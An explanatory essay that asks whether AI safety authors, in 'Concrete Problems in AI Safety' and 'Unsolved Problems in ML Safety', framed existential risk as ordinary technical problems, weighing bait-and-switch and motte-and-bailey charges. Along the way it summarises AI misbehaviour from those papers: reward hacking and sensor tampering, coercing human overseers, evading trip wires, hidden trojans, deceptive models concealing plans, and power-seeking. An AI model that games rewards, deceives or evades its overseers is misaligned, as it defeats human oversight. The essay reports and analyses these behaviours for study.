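# The defence of presenting AI risk to scientists as ordinary technical problems

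## How AI risk was presented to machine learning researchers

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some people use the term for work on any such harm, including wrong medical diagnoses and road crashes. Others use it mainly for work on catastrophic harm from systems much more capable than today's. They often have in mind existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

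Worry about an AI catastrophe predates the methods behind today's AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces it from I. J. Good's 1965 paper on machines that design better machines to the later writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Until then the work was largely theoretical, and much of the discussion took place in online communities and dedicated research centres. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules, had begun a rapid rise around 2012. Its researchers were building the systems, so anyone who wanted those systems to be safer needed their attention.

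In this report, audience-tailored framing means choosing vocabulary, examples and stated motives to suit a particular readership. One form is near-term framing, in which an author presents a problem through the failures of current or soon-expected systems and leaves long-term catastrophe in the background. Critics have called its use in AI safety a bait-and-switch, meaning that an author attracts people with one offer while intending to supply another. Two papers, from 2016 and 2021, illustrate such framing.

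### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed five research problems to the machine learning community. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's machine learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper covered accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. It used the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because the direct route is faster, or experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. It might also throw away a stray mobile phone along with sweet wrappers, because its owners cannot check every decision. These examples illustrate three of the problems, and the other two matter most for the later argument.

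Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used to train or judge a system while defeating that measure's purpose. It arises readily in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Suppose designers reward an office-cleaning robot whenever it sees no mess. It could clean the office, but it could also switch off its camera, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from the people who would point out new messes. If the designers reward it for each mess it cleans, it has a reason to make more. A stand-in measure doesn't solve the problem either. A designer might notice that good cleaning normally uses up bleach and reward the robot for using it, only for the robot to pour bleach down the drain.

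Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it encounters in use. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because its training included no pets. Amodei and colleagues stressed that such a system can be confidently wrong. They had seen this in speech recognition, where a program trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones but still reported high confidence.

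### Long-term risk in "Concrete Problems"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in its opening paragraph, among works on the longer-term implications of powerful AI. It cites the book again a little later as an example of a public discussion that had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. The paper argues that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. It favours framing accident risk in terms of practical, though "often quite general", problems with current methods.

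The authors openly chose this framing, and the reason they gave was methodological, concerning experiments and precision. This statement doesn't indicate how likely they thought the extreme scenarios were.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example, but several technical passages describe more serious dangers. The section on reward hacking says that a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward, and that an agent rewarded by a human may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The paper proposes "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal an agent trying to cheat, but acknowledges that a capable enough agent might recognise them and misbehave less visibly elsewhere. It also describes an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly believes a region is short of electricity. The paper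 never connects these cases to the survival of humanity. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear anywhere from the abstract to the acknowledgements, and "catastrophe" refers to events such as the crash of a robot helicopter.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses related efforts in Section 8, after all five problems. Under the heading "Futurist Community" it describes the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and says that MIRI had already studied some of the same issues at a more philosophical level. One of these was wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. The paper had earlier introduced reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. It distinguishes its own work by its focus on experiments with modern systems, which it says should help against many kinds of risk, "both short- and long-term".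 This is the paper's plainest claim of long-term relevance, and a reader who stopped at the technical sections would have missed it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concluded that small accidents seemed "a very concrete threat". It called the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge", but said it was prudent to develop an approach to safety that would remain relevant as autonomous systems grew more powerful. It did not specify how large these accidents might be.

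The acknowledgements add some evidence about the authors' connections. Paul Christiano, one of the six, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The authors thanked the philosopher Toby Ord, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, Jessica Taylor and Daniel Dewey, alongside prominent machine learning researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, Ian Goodfellow and Jeff Dean. The names appear without affiliations, so only readers who already knew of these people would have recognised the connections. Readers could work out Dewey's from the paper itself, since Section 8 cites a 2014 article of his as an example of the Future of Humanity Institute's research. In the same section, the authors credit informal writing on AI safety by two of them, including Christiano's series of essays "AI Control", with inspiring parts of the paper.

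A careful reader in 2016 could have learned that the six authors knew the literature on superintelligence, took advice from people close to it, and expected their work to help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones. But a grant and a conversation are weak evidence of what someone believes, and none of this establishes that fear of existential catastrophe was the chief motive of any of the six.

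### "Unsolved Problems" and the post that followed

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was a successor to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both. It divided the safety of machine learning (ML) into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events, and monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment means building systems that safely pursue human values, and systemic safety means using ML against wider dangers, such as cyberattacks, that affect how people handle ML systems. The authors wrote that they had concentrated on experimental work because they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers.

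"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" was more direct about the long term than its predecessors. Its first page defined ML safety research as work to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare events with very large effects. Most of its examples were nonetheless familiar: stop signs that a self-driving car misreads, the 2010 stock market crash in which automated traders wiped out a trillion dollars within minutes, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The main text introduced global catastrophe with the example of the Cold War, when misunderstandings over nuclear weapons "exposed humanity to several close calls". The paper also warned that advanced systems might learn to deceive the people who approve their work, and that they might develop unintended goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking.

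The strongest language is in the appendix, which follows the reference list. The authors sorted twelve problems by the risks that progress would reduce, and marked all of them as bearing on future risks, a category covering mid- to long-term challenges. They also rated each problem's importance from one to three dots. One dot meant that progress reduces risks of catastrophes, two that it directly reduces risks from "potential permanent catastrophes", and three that it directly reduces risks from "more plausible permanent catastrophes". None of the problems received one dot, seven received two, and five received three, including anomaly detection, hidden functions in models, and the gaming of proxy measures.

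"Permanent catastrophe" comes close to existential risk as defined above, although the paper does not define the phrase. The word "existential" occurs only once in the document, in the reference list, where it is part of the title of a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. The body of the paper describes that report as an extensive commentary on safety research directions. The scores appear in a revised version of the paper, in which "systemic safety" has replaced "External Safety", the label used when the paper was announced, so early readers may not have seen exactly this text. The acknowledgements record that Dan Hendrycks, the first author, held fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes included catastrophic risks from AI.

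The 2021 paper looks much like its predecessor, with more emphasis on long-term concerns, but a later post sets it apart. The post was the fifth in a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In it, Hendrycks and his co-author explained that the paper addressed academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then revisited many of the same problems and explained how they bear on existential risk.

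| Problem | Emphasis in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues | Emphasis in the forum post by Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Operators of hazardous systems need warnings with few false alarms; detectors can also expose malicious users | A detector could serve as a watchdog against rogue AI and help to find engineered pathogens |
| Hidden "trojan" behaviour | An intruder wearing a particular piece of jewellery could get past a face-recognition lock | A misaligned AI could behave well until a sudden "treacherous turn" |
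| Honest outputs | Human monitors need an accurate impression of what a model knows | A deceptive model could conceal its plans until people can no longer correct it |
| Cyberdefence | Automated attacks could destroy power grids and threaten international security | Cyberattacks are among the fastest ways for a superintelligence to influence the world |

The two texts differ in emphasis but overlap a good deal. Some sentences on honesty and on unsettled moral questions appear almost word for word in both, and the paper also warns about deceptive agents. The gap is wider on systemic safety, which in the paper concerns the setting in which people use ML systems. The post introduced it as "using AI for furthering longtermist or EA goals" (EA is effective altruism, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). The selection of problems also changed. Power-seeking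 gets part of one sentence in the paper, while the post opens with "power-averseness", meaning methods to stop AI systems from gaining more power than they need, and its authors gave this their top rating for importance.

Hendrycks and his co-author also commented on how academics would receive particular topics. They called faithful outputs "a very easy sell to the ML community". On trojans, they saw an opportunity to steer an existing field towards "greater x-risk (existential risk) relevance". These remarks are direct evidence that the expected reception influenced how they presented the work. "Concrete Problems" contains no such evidence about its own authors. The remarks are not evidence that the reasons in the paper were insincere, because a person can believe both that trojans threaten door locks today and that studying them may prevent something far worse.

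### Words, examples and motives

An author who reframes a problem can change the words, the examples or the stated motive, and each change has a different effect. The change from "x-risk" in the forum post to "permanent catastrophes" in the appendix barely affects the meaning. "Accident" is a much broader term that covers a bottle of wasted bleach as well as the end of civilisation, so a reader who sees only that word may never think of the end of civilisation.

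An example can show the same mechanism at a smaller scale. Burden recounted Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. The machine also has reason to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. The cleaning robot that breaks a vase on its way across the room has the same fault in its instructions. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective that mentions one aspect of the environment may imply indifference to all the others. The machine's resistance to its overseers also has a counterpart, in the robot that hides from people who would report more messes. The robot examples leave out the capability that makes the paperclip machine impossible to stop. Whether they are a fair guide to the larger case depends on how the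 fault behaves as capability grows, which changing the example cannot settle.

Researchers can change the stated motive for a project without changing the research. A team could run the same experiment on the same data whether it was building an anomaly detector to protect hospital patients or to catch a rogue AI. Hendrycks and his co-author relied on this when they replaced the reasons given in "Unsolved Problems" with reasons drawn from existential risk, but referred readers to the paper for specific project ideas. The two presentations differed in disclosure, which means stating a motive where the people relying on the work can reasonably be expected to find it. An academic reader of "Unsolved Problems" would have found the emphasis on long-term risks on the first page and the permanent catastrophes in an appendix, but the remark about what that reader was ready to hear was on a forum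 for effective altruists.

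## The charge of bait-and-switch

Someone making this accusation might imagine a professor of machine learning who reads a paper about cleaning robots and speech recognition and agrees that the failures in it matter. She gives the topic some of her laboratory's time, reviews papers on it and encourages students to take it up. Later she learns that the authors were mainly worried about a superintelligent machine that kills everyone, which she considers a fantasy. She still thinks the failures are real, but she complains that the authors expected her to refuse if they told her what the work was for, so they told her something else.

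Critics call this kind of conduct bait-and-switch or motte-and-bailey. The terms describe different faults, and each accusation needs different evidence.

### An insincere offer

Bait-and-switch is a retail term with an official definition. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, has guides on the practice. *Guides Against Bait Advertising* (2014), in the print edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates them to November 1967, and the government's online edition, the eCFR, still lists them. The full text, *16 CFR Part 238*, defines bait advertising as "an alluring but insincere offer" of something the advertiser does not intend or want to sell. The advertiser wants to sell the customer something else, usually at a higher price, and uses the advertisement mainly to find interested people.

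A bait-and-switch depends on an insincere offer. A shop that advertises a cheap television and gladly sells it has made a sincere offer, even if the owner hopes customers will buy a larger one. Bait-and-switch rules don't govern research papers, but the comparison raises a useful question about what a research agenda offers.

If scientists were being offered a list of problems, the offer is hard to call insincere. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on reward hacking and distribution shift, and Hendrycks's forum post sent readers back to the 2021 paper for project ideas, so they apparently wanted people to do the work they advertised. A critic has a better case if the offer was membership of a field meant to make ordinary systems dependable, because the authors might have wanted the experiments done and still had little interest in building that field.

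Two provisions in the guides support the critic. First, a merchant who secures the first contact by deception has broken the law even if the buyer later learns the facts. By analogy, a candid forum post could not repair a deceptive paper, though "Unsolved Problems" was partly open about long-term risks. Second, a merchant who sells some of the advertised goods may still be running a bait-and-switch. According to a note in the guides, such sales can be "a mere incidental byproduct" of the scheme that lends it "an aura of legitimacy". So a defender cannot settle the matter by pointing to good published experiments on reward hacking.

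The guides also list conduct that counts as evidence of a bait scheme, such as refusing to show the advertised goods, disparaging them, stocking too few, penalising staff who sell them, or taking a deposit on them and then steering the customer to something more expensive. A research group would be doing something similar if it recruited students to make image recognition more reliable, then told them the topic was trivial and moved them to work on superintelligence. Such conduct would be much stronger evidence of bait-and-switch than an author's private opinion about the future.

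### A shifting claim

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared certain doctrines to a medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was desirable land inside a ditch, and its owners could defend it only against a light attack. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but almost impregnable. A motte-and-bailey doctrine combines an attractive claim that is hard to defend with a dull one that is easy to defend. Its supporters advance the attractive claim, retreat to the dull one when challenged, and return to the attractive one once the critics have gone. Shackel called this "systematic vacillation".

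One of Shackel's examples shows how a single word can allow the retreat. Michel Foucault made striking claims about truth and power, but also defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition in Foucault's sentences, the striking claims became ordinary remarks about institutions.

The same test applies to "AI safety", which has a broad and a narrow sense. Suppose a speaker argues that a tenth of all spending on AI research should go to safety, because AI could wipe out humanity. A sceptic objects, and the speaker replies that surely nobody wants hospitals to use faulty software. If the speaker returns to the extinction argument once the sceptic has left, the exchange fits Shackel's pattern. Faulty hospital software is a reason to spend something on safety, but it doesn't support the claim about extinction.

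The blogger Scott Alexander helped to popularise the term "motte and bailey", and his post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) gives an example from debates about the future of AI. Some people defend their certainty about a coming "singularity" by defining it as a time when technology is too different to imagine. Elsewhere they use the word for an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario that needs far more evidence.

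Shackel thought that diagnosing a doctrine in this way was "invariably fatal" to it. The blog post *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) identified this as one of his stronger claims and said that obscurities in his discussion complicate those claims. The diagnosis is certainly not fatal in the case of AI risk. It would show that a speaker had argued badly or dishonestly, but it would not change the chance of an AI catastrophe.

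A motte-and-bailey begins with a bold claim and retreats from it when challenged, whereas a bait-and-switch begins with a modest offer and can succeed without anyone objecting. "Concrete Problems" alone cannot be a motte-and-bailey, because it makes no bold claim about extinction from which to retreat. Somebody else could use the paper as a motte by predicting extinction and then citing the cleaning robot when a sceptic objected. To prove that, an accuser would need the speaker's statements from before and after the objection, but to prove a bait-and-switch they would need to know what the paper was meant to achieve and what its audience was led to expect.

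### The charge as an argument

Published critics tend to press one part of the complaint or another. Put together, the bait-and-switch charge has four premises:

1. The authors have an aim that they do not state to their audience, namely preventing an existential catastrophe.
2. They present a different aim, such as making present systems reliable, as the reason for the work.
3. The audience relies on the aim presented when it gives money, time or standing.
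4. The audience would have acted differently had it known the unstated aim.

The conclusion is that the authors gained support by misleading the people who gave it.

For the first premise, critics can point to the history of the ideas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes "Concrete Problems" as turning the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. It connects harmful side effects with Bostrom's paperclip machine, and reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines. This is good evidence of where the problems came from, but weaker evidence of the aims behind "Concrete Problems", since a researcher can take up someone's problem without sharing their reasons for studying it.

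Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives some support to the second premise. They knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, and they suggested reasons for this that don't involve concealment. Existential safety is hard for any single researcher to pursue because it involves so many people, present and future, and computer scientists were not in the habit of assessing in their publications how new technologies might do harm.

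Critch and Krueger named existential risk in the title of their 2020 paper. Critch later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had avoided "AI safety" or "some other glomarization", a word for refusing to confirm or deny something. He thought existential risk was too near for people to put off. The paper shows that researchers could write openly about the subject by then, but not how a machine learning conference would have received such a paper in 2016.

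The standing mentioned in the third premise is less visible than money but may matter as much. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the boundaries of a discipline affect which researchers count as experts and who takes part in public and political discussion. A professor who treats AI safety as a branch of engineering helps AI safety researchers to be heard on other subjects, including extinction. She may object to that more than to the time she spent working on distribution shift.

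The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. It can also be partly true. If the professor had known what the advocates of distribution shift research believed, she might still have studied the problem but refused to lend her name to their workshop. In that case, their silence gained them her endorsement but did not affect her research.

Some of the premises can be true while others are false. If the first two are true and the fourth is false, the authors hid something that would have changed nobody's mind. If only the last two are true, the audience misunderstood the authors' aims, and the authors may not be to blame.

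### Critics who doubt the danger

Several outside critics object instead that people talk about extinction too much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, all AI researchers, argued this in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. They called extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario that depends on dubious assumptions". They thought society should be concerned foremost with the suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technologies can cause. They added that researchers can help reduce existential risk by working on "tangible and pressing challenges", without making extinction a global priority. That advice is close to the approach of Amodei and colleagues, and it offers little support to a critic who thinks researchers mentioned extinction too rarely.

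Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, also object mainly to priorities. One complaint is about an "illusion of neutrality". Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so a programme to prevent it can look neutral. They argue that the calculations behind it favour one kind of ethics, because these multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future people. Human dignity and rights do not fit easily into such a calculation and are overlooked.

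Müller and Spielkamp also describe the money and influence behind the programme. They cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, and report that one of its fellowships placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about extinction had access to a lawmaker, but it is not evidence that the fellow or the funder concealed anything from him.

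Their argument does support the fourth premise in another way. Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present harms and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this breaks down when one side treats extinction as categorically more important, because its method will then put preventing extinction ahead of reducing present harms whenever the two compete. If they are right, someone who joins a shared project to reduce present harms has a practical reason to ask what the other members want, since partners who agree on this year's experiments may still disagree about next year's budget.

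Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues come closer to the question of undisclosed motives. Their study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examined how a community shaped by effective altruism develops and spreads its ideas. It listed research papers among the channels, along with online community-building, forecasting and prize competitions. Ahmed presented the work in progress at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, whose announcement said that people who want to evaluate the community's claims need to understand its culture because it "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarised the study's findings as close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group's outsized influence on policy. Such a community may be hard for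 outsiders to understand even if its members hide nothing.

Other critics look for a hidden motive behind the open warnings. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that several organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety, raise money by convincing donors that the existential danger is real. He said he did not question their sincerity, but thought the incentives deserved examination. His remark counts against one version of the bait-and-switch charge, since those donors knew what they were funding. An essay in Undark went further and suggested that AI scientists may talk of extinction to make their products seem powerful: "Doomsaying is great marketing." This reverses the charge against near-term framing, because the catastrophe becomes the bait used to sell an ordinary product.

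### Critics who share the fear

Some of the harshest accusations of concealment have come from people who expect a catastrophe. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, accused colleagues of hiding their real views on policy. The reasoning they had heard was that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would be best but is infeasible, and that anyone who calls for it will lose credibility on smaller measures. On this view, it is better to argue for the smaller measures and be tactical about the rest, without telling an outright lie.

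Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably lead people "to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to safety conditions for building more powerful models. They claimed that many people loudly endorsed these policies while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped building such models. Outsiders then told Leahy and Alfour that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. By their account, hiding these beliefs misled politicians and made honest advocates look like a fringe.

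The evidence is hard to check because it comes from private conversations with people the post mostly does not name. It does single out Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", for "the loudest silence". He replied in the comments that he did not think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said slower, later development would lower the risk of catastrophe. Another commenter argued that many of the accused did not hold the belief attributed to them, since they thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below ten per cent. A colleague of Christiano's objected to accusing anyone of bad faith without very strong evidence, arguing that people who treat each other's words as calculated moves can no longer reason together.

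Leahy and Alfour's argument is about policy advice and applies less directly to research papers. A politician who asks an expert what to do needs to know what the expert would do, and doesn't find out if the expert recommends a reporting rule but privately wants a ban. A reader of an experiment on reward hacking mainly wants to know whether the result is correct, and the experimenter's hopes for humanity have little bearing on that.

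A research agenda falls somewhere between the two, because it is advice about what to work on. An academic who used "Unsolved Problems" to choose a topic missed part of that advice, because the paper barely mentioned the power-seeking that Hendrycks and his co-author stressed on the forum. Still, Leahy and Alfour asked only that people write their beliefs publicly, and a forum post is public. The remaining dispute is whether the academic could reasonably have been expected to find the post.

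Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more practical case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argued that people who hide their main fear are less persuasive. His chief example was SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to speak plainly about extinction and to propose stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed.

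A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, and that a milder version might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill was already too mild. He noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance described AI regulation as competition with China or protection for established firms, and had not understood that anyone was trying to prevent extinction. He thought that a listener who did hear about extinction would find it "fishy" that the remedy was an annual report.

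Soares admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. He offered other evidence from early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. His friend was surprised by the endorsements and remained unsure about SB 1047, because bluntness that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. This caution applies even more to a paper from 2016.

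Soares judges courage by what a speaker says, not by their tone. He gives the example of someone who says everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. He calls this cowardly if the speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger, but the same statement would be honest from someone whose chief worry is bioweapons. He also allows that a speaker can state a belief politely, offer to explain it another time, and meanwhile work with a listener who disagrees where their interests overlap.

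That suggests a way of combining near-term research with disclosure, but the argument about SB 1047 does not apply well to the research itself. A weak law looks suspicious beside a warning of extinction because lawmakers could have written a stronger one, whereas a small experiment looks normal because most research on large problems proceeds that way. One commenter on the post also separated two questions that Soares had run together, agreeing that people who share their concerns should do so without embarrassment, but was not convinced that they should always share them. Researchers writing a technical paper face the question of whether to share their concerns at all, and evidence that blunt speakers persuade politicians does not settle it.

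### One author or a whole field

The same words can be honest from one person and evasive from another, so a charge of insincerity has to be about a particular person. The forum post is evidence about Hendrycks and the person who wrote it with him. It does not show what John Schulman or Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote "Unsolved Problems", wanted from the paper. Bostrom's book cannot supply the missing evidence, even if every author had read it.

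The accuser's own evidence can also undermine a charge against one person. An anonymous thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, mocked Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, for putting an old doctrine into machine learning jargon for a leading conference. But the thread quotes the paper's abstract, which warns that misaligned AGI "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". Readers might think the argument poor, but Ngo stated the danger openly in the new vocabulary.

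A charge of bait-and-switch is harder to assess against a group than against one person, because the group's members sincerely say different things. If a philosopher writes a book warning that AI could cause extinction, and an engineer who doubts this studies speech recognition, neither has misled anyone, although both may describe their work as AI safety. A critic who treats the book as evidence of the engineer's secret purpose has invented a motive. The comparison with bait advertising would fit better if an organisation concealed its aim and hired the engineer to attract recruits. The organisation would then be insincere, even though the engineer believed everything they said.

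The term "motte-and-bailey" is easier to apply to a group, because Shackel used it for doctrines, including whole bodies of belief. Some supporters can make the bold claim while others defend the modest one. This is a fault only if they share the doctrine, not merely a phrase, and benefit from the confusion.

Alexander described an opposite error, the "weak man", in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentative member of a group to discredit the rest. A critic of AI safety could do this by quoting the field's most extreme forecaster against a researcher who studies faulty sensors. The researcher could commit the first error in reply, by defending the forecaster with a remark about faulty sensors. Alexander's remedy was to drop the disputed word and state the actual claim. Someone making the bait-and-switch charge would therefore name the author, the audience, the sentence that misled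 the audience, and what the audience gave as a result.

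## The reply from the conventions of grants and papers

A defender of near-term framing can admit that some authors had a larger purpose than the one they described, and still argue that this is normal. A biologist who hopes to slow human ageing asks a research council for three years' funding to find out what one protein does in a worm. The reviewers can judge whether she has the skill and equipment for that, and when the grant ends they can see whether she did it, but they have no way to judge a plan to slow human ageing. They also write applications, so they know that few people devote a career to a worm protein for its own sake.

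On this view, Amodei and colleagues did what the biologist does. Nobody in 2016 could run an experiment on a superintelligent machine, but a laboratory could test how well a speech recogniser detected its own errors. The defender can add that the convention also restrains authors. Someone who justified every experiment on noisy recordings by the survival of humanity would overstate the experiments' importance. Readers know the convention, so an author's silence about a long-term aim does not mislead them into thinking the author has none.

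This defence depends on how scientists write and how others read their work. Studies from outside AI do show that the reasons scientists give often differ from the reasons they have. But in many of these cases scientists added a distant benefit to please a funder, whereas the AI safety authors left one out.

### What a paper leaves out

Medawar (1964), a British biologist and Nobel laureate, gave the best-known account of the gap in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* He answered yes, meaning that a paper misrepresents the thinking that led to the work, not that scientists misreport their facts or interpret them dishonestly.

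He criticised the standard layout of a biology paper. In the results section, the author lists facts and must not comment on their significance. In the discussion, the author pretends to wonder for the first time whether the facts mean anything. This layout suggests that the scientist made observations without preconceptions and then derived a theory from them. Medawar thought nobody works like this. In his view, scientists start with an expectation, often little more than a guess, and it determines which experiments they do and which observations they treat as relevant. He wanted authors to put the discussion first and to stop being ashamed of where their hypotheses came from.

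Suppose a researcher reads Bostrom on deceptive machines, tests a simple game-playing program for something similar, and writes the paper as though the program's odd behaviour had prompted the research. Medawar described this kind of paper and noted that editors often insist on the form. This helps the defender, because an author who follows an editor's rules is not necessarily hiding anything.

Medawar is an awkward source for this defence, though, because he called the result "a totally misleading narrative" and wanted scientists to abandon it. He was also talking about where ideas come from, while critics of AI safety complain about what the work is for. Omitting a project's purpose is more serious than omitting the history of a hypothesis, because the reader may miss a reason to withhold support.

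In *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, Howitt and Wilson (2014) returned to the talk, which they date to 1963, and warned that the sanitised form can mislead students about how science works. A first-year student may not know about a convention that an experienced biologist knows to allow for. A research agenda in AI safety also reaches both students and experienced scientists, and the students are the ones deciding what to do for the next five years.

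### Labels that change with the listener

Scientists also describe the same work differently to different people. In *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice*, Calvert (2004) identified six current definitions of "basic research" from interviews with British and American scientists and policy-makers. For a 2006 paper, she talked to 49 researchers and policy-makers in the two countries. According to *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?*, an article in the magazine Science|Business, she concluded that the term has "a flexible repertoire of characteristics", which scientists and policy-makers draw on selectively to protect their interests and ideals. The magazine's own example was a researcher who, when asked whether a business could use the work, objects that it is "pure research".

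Hoffman made a similar point about the boundary between basic and applied science. Research that counts as basic in one setting may count as applied in another, and he argued that no single way of drawing the line is correct.

"AI safety" is a flexible label of this sort, and Calvert's findings suggest that such labels can spread without anyone planning to deceive. Her policy-makers used the term "basic research" as selectively as her scientists did, so funders take part in the practice too. But a study of proteins can be both basic and applied, and someone who hears one description would probably accept the other. Hendrycks and his co-author thought that many academics would not have been receptive to hearing their problems described in terms of AI risk. A convention that lets scientists choose between two acceptable descriptions doesn't obviously extend to a description that the audience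 would reject.

### Fitting the research to the money

The defender also assumes that only the description changes, and that the experiments would be the same whoever paid for them. *The art of getting funded* (Laudel, 2006) gives a reason to doubt this. Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made researchers more dependent on outside money. The physicists had developed strategies for selecting funders and adapting their research. These strategies differed between the two countries because of their funding conditions, and also between top scientists and the rest. Adapting the research affected its content, including its quality.

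In a later handbook chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) described four broad responses: changing the content of research, trying to change the funding environment, finding new ways of acquiring resources, and using existing resources differently. In *The Way We Ask for Money*, Serrano Velarde (2018) cited evidence that researchers in competitive funding systems tend to fit their agendas to the available programmes and avoid risky projects altogether.

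If the same thing happens in AI safety, the people with most cause for complaint may be those who share the fear of extinction. Suppose a donor pays a laboratory to reduce that risk, and the laboratory chooses only problems that machine learning conferences already welcome. The conference reviewers get the work they expected, but the donor gets another study of misread stop signs and an annual report with a paragraph about superintelligence. "Unsolved Problems" contains almost nothing on power-seeking, which may be a sign of the pressure to choose problems that conferences welcome.

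### The decline of basic neuroscience

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, includes an institute for brain and nerve disorders known as NINDS. NINDS has figures on how scientists framed their work over 25 years because its staff classify every grant they fund. They count research on the normal nervous system as purely basic. Research is basic but disease-related if it investigates how diseases work or "derives its primary rationale from diseases". NINDS's *Advancing Fundamental Neuroscience Research* (2023) reported that the purely basic share of new grants fell from almost 60 per cent in 1997 to less than 30 per cent in 2011. The share has stayed between 25 and 30 per cent since 2012.

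In 2014 the institute's director, Story Landis, published an analysis of the decline. According to a summary in Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, scientists had submitted fewer basic proposals, and reviewers had not been hostile to the ones they received. Loma Linda University's *Francis Collins Emphasizes NIH Commitment to Basic Research* (2016) quotes a letter from NIH leaders saying that basic proposals "did substantially better in review" than applied ones. *Message From the President*, a Society for Neuroscience column, reports that applications for disease-focused basic research had meanwhile increased. Landis was concerned that scientists mistakenly thought her institute cared only about disease.

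This is good evidence that scientists adjust to what they think a funder wants. It also shows that they can be wrong about it. Hendrycks and his co-author judged what academics would accept without testing it, and the neuroscientists who avoided basic proposals were presumably just as confident in their own judgement. But if only the strongest laboratories still dared to submit basic proposals, those proposals would have received good review scores even if reviewers were somewhat prejudiced against them, and a weaker laboratory might have been right to mention a disease.

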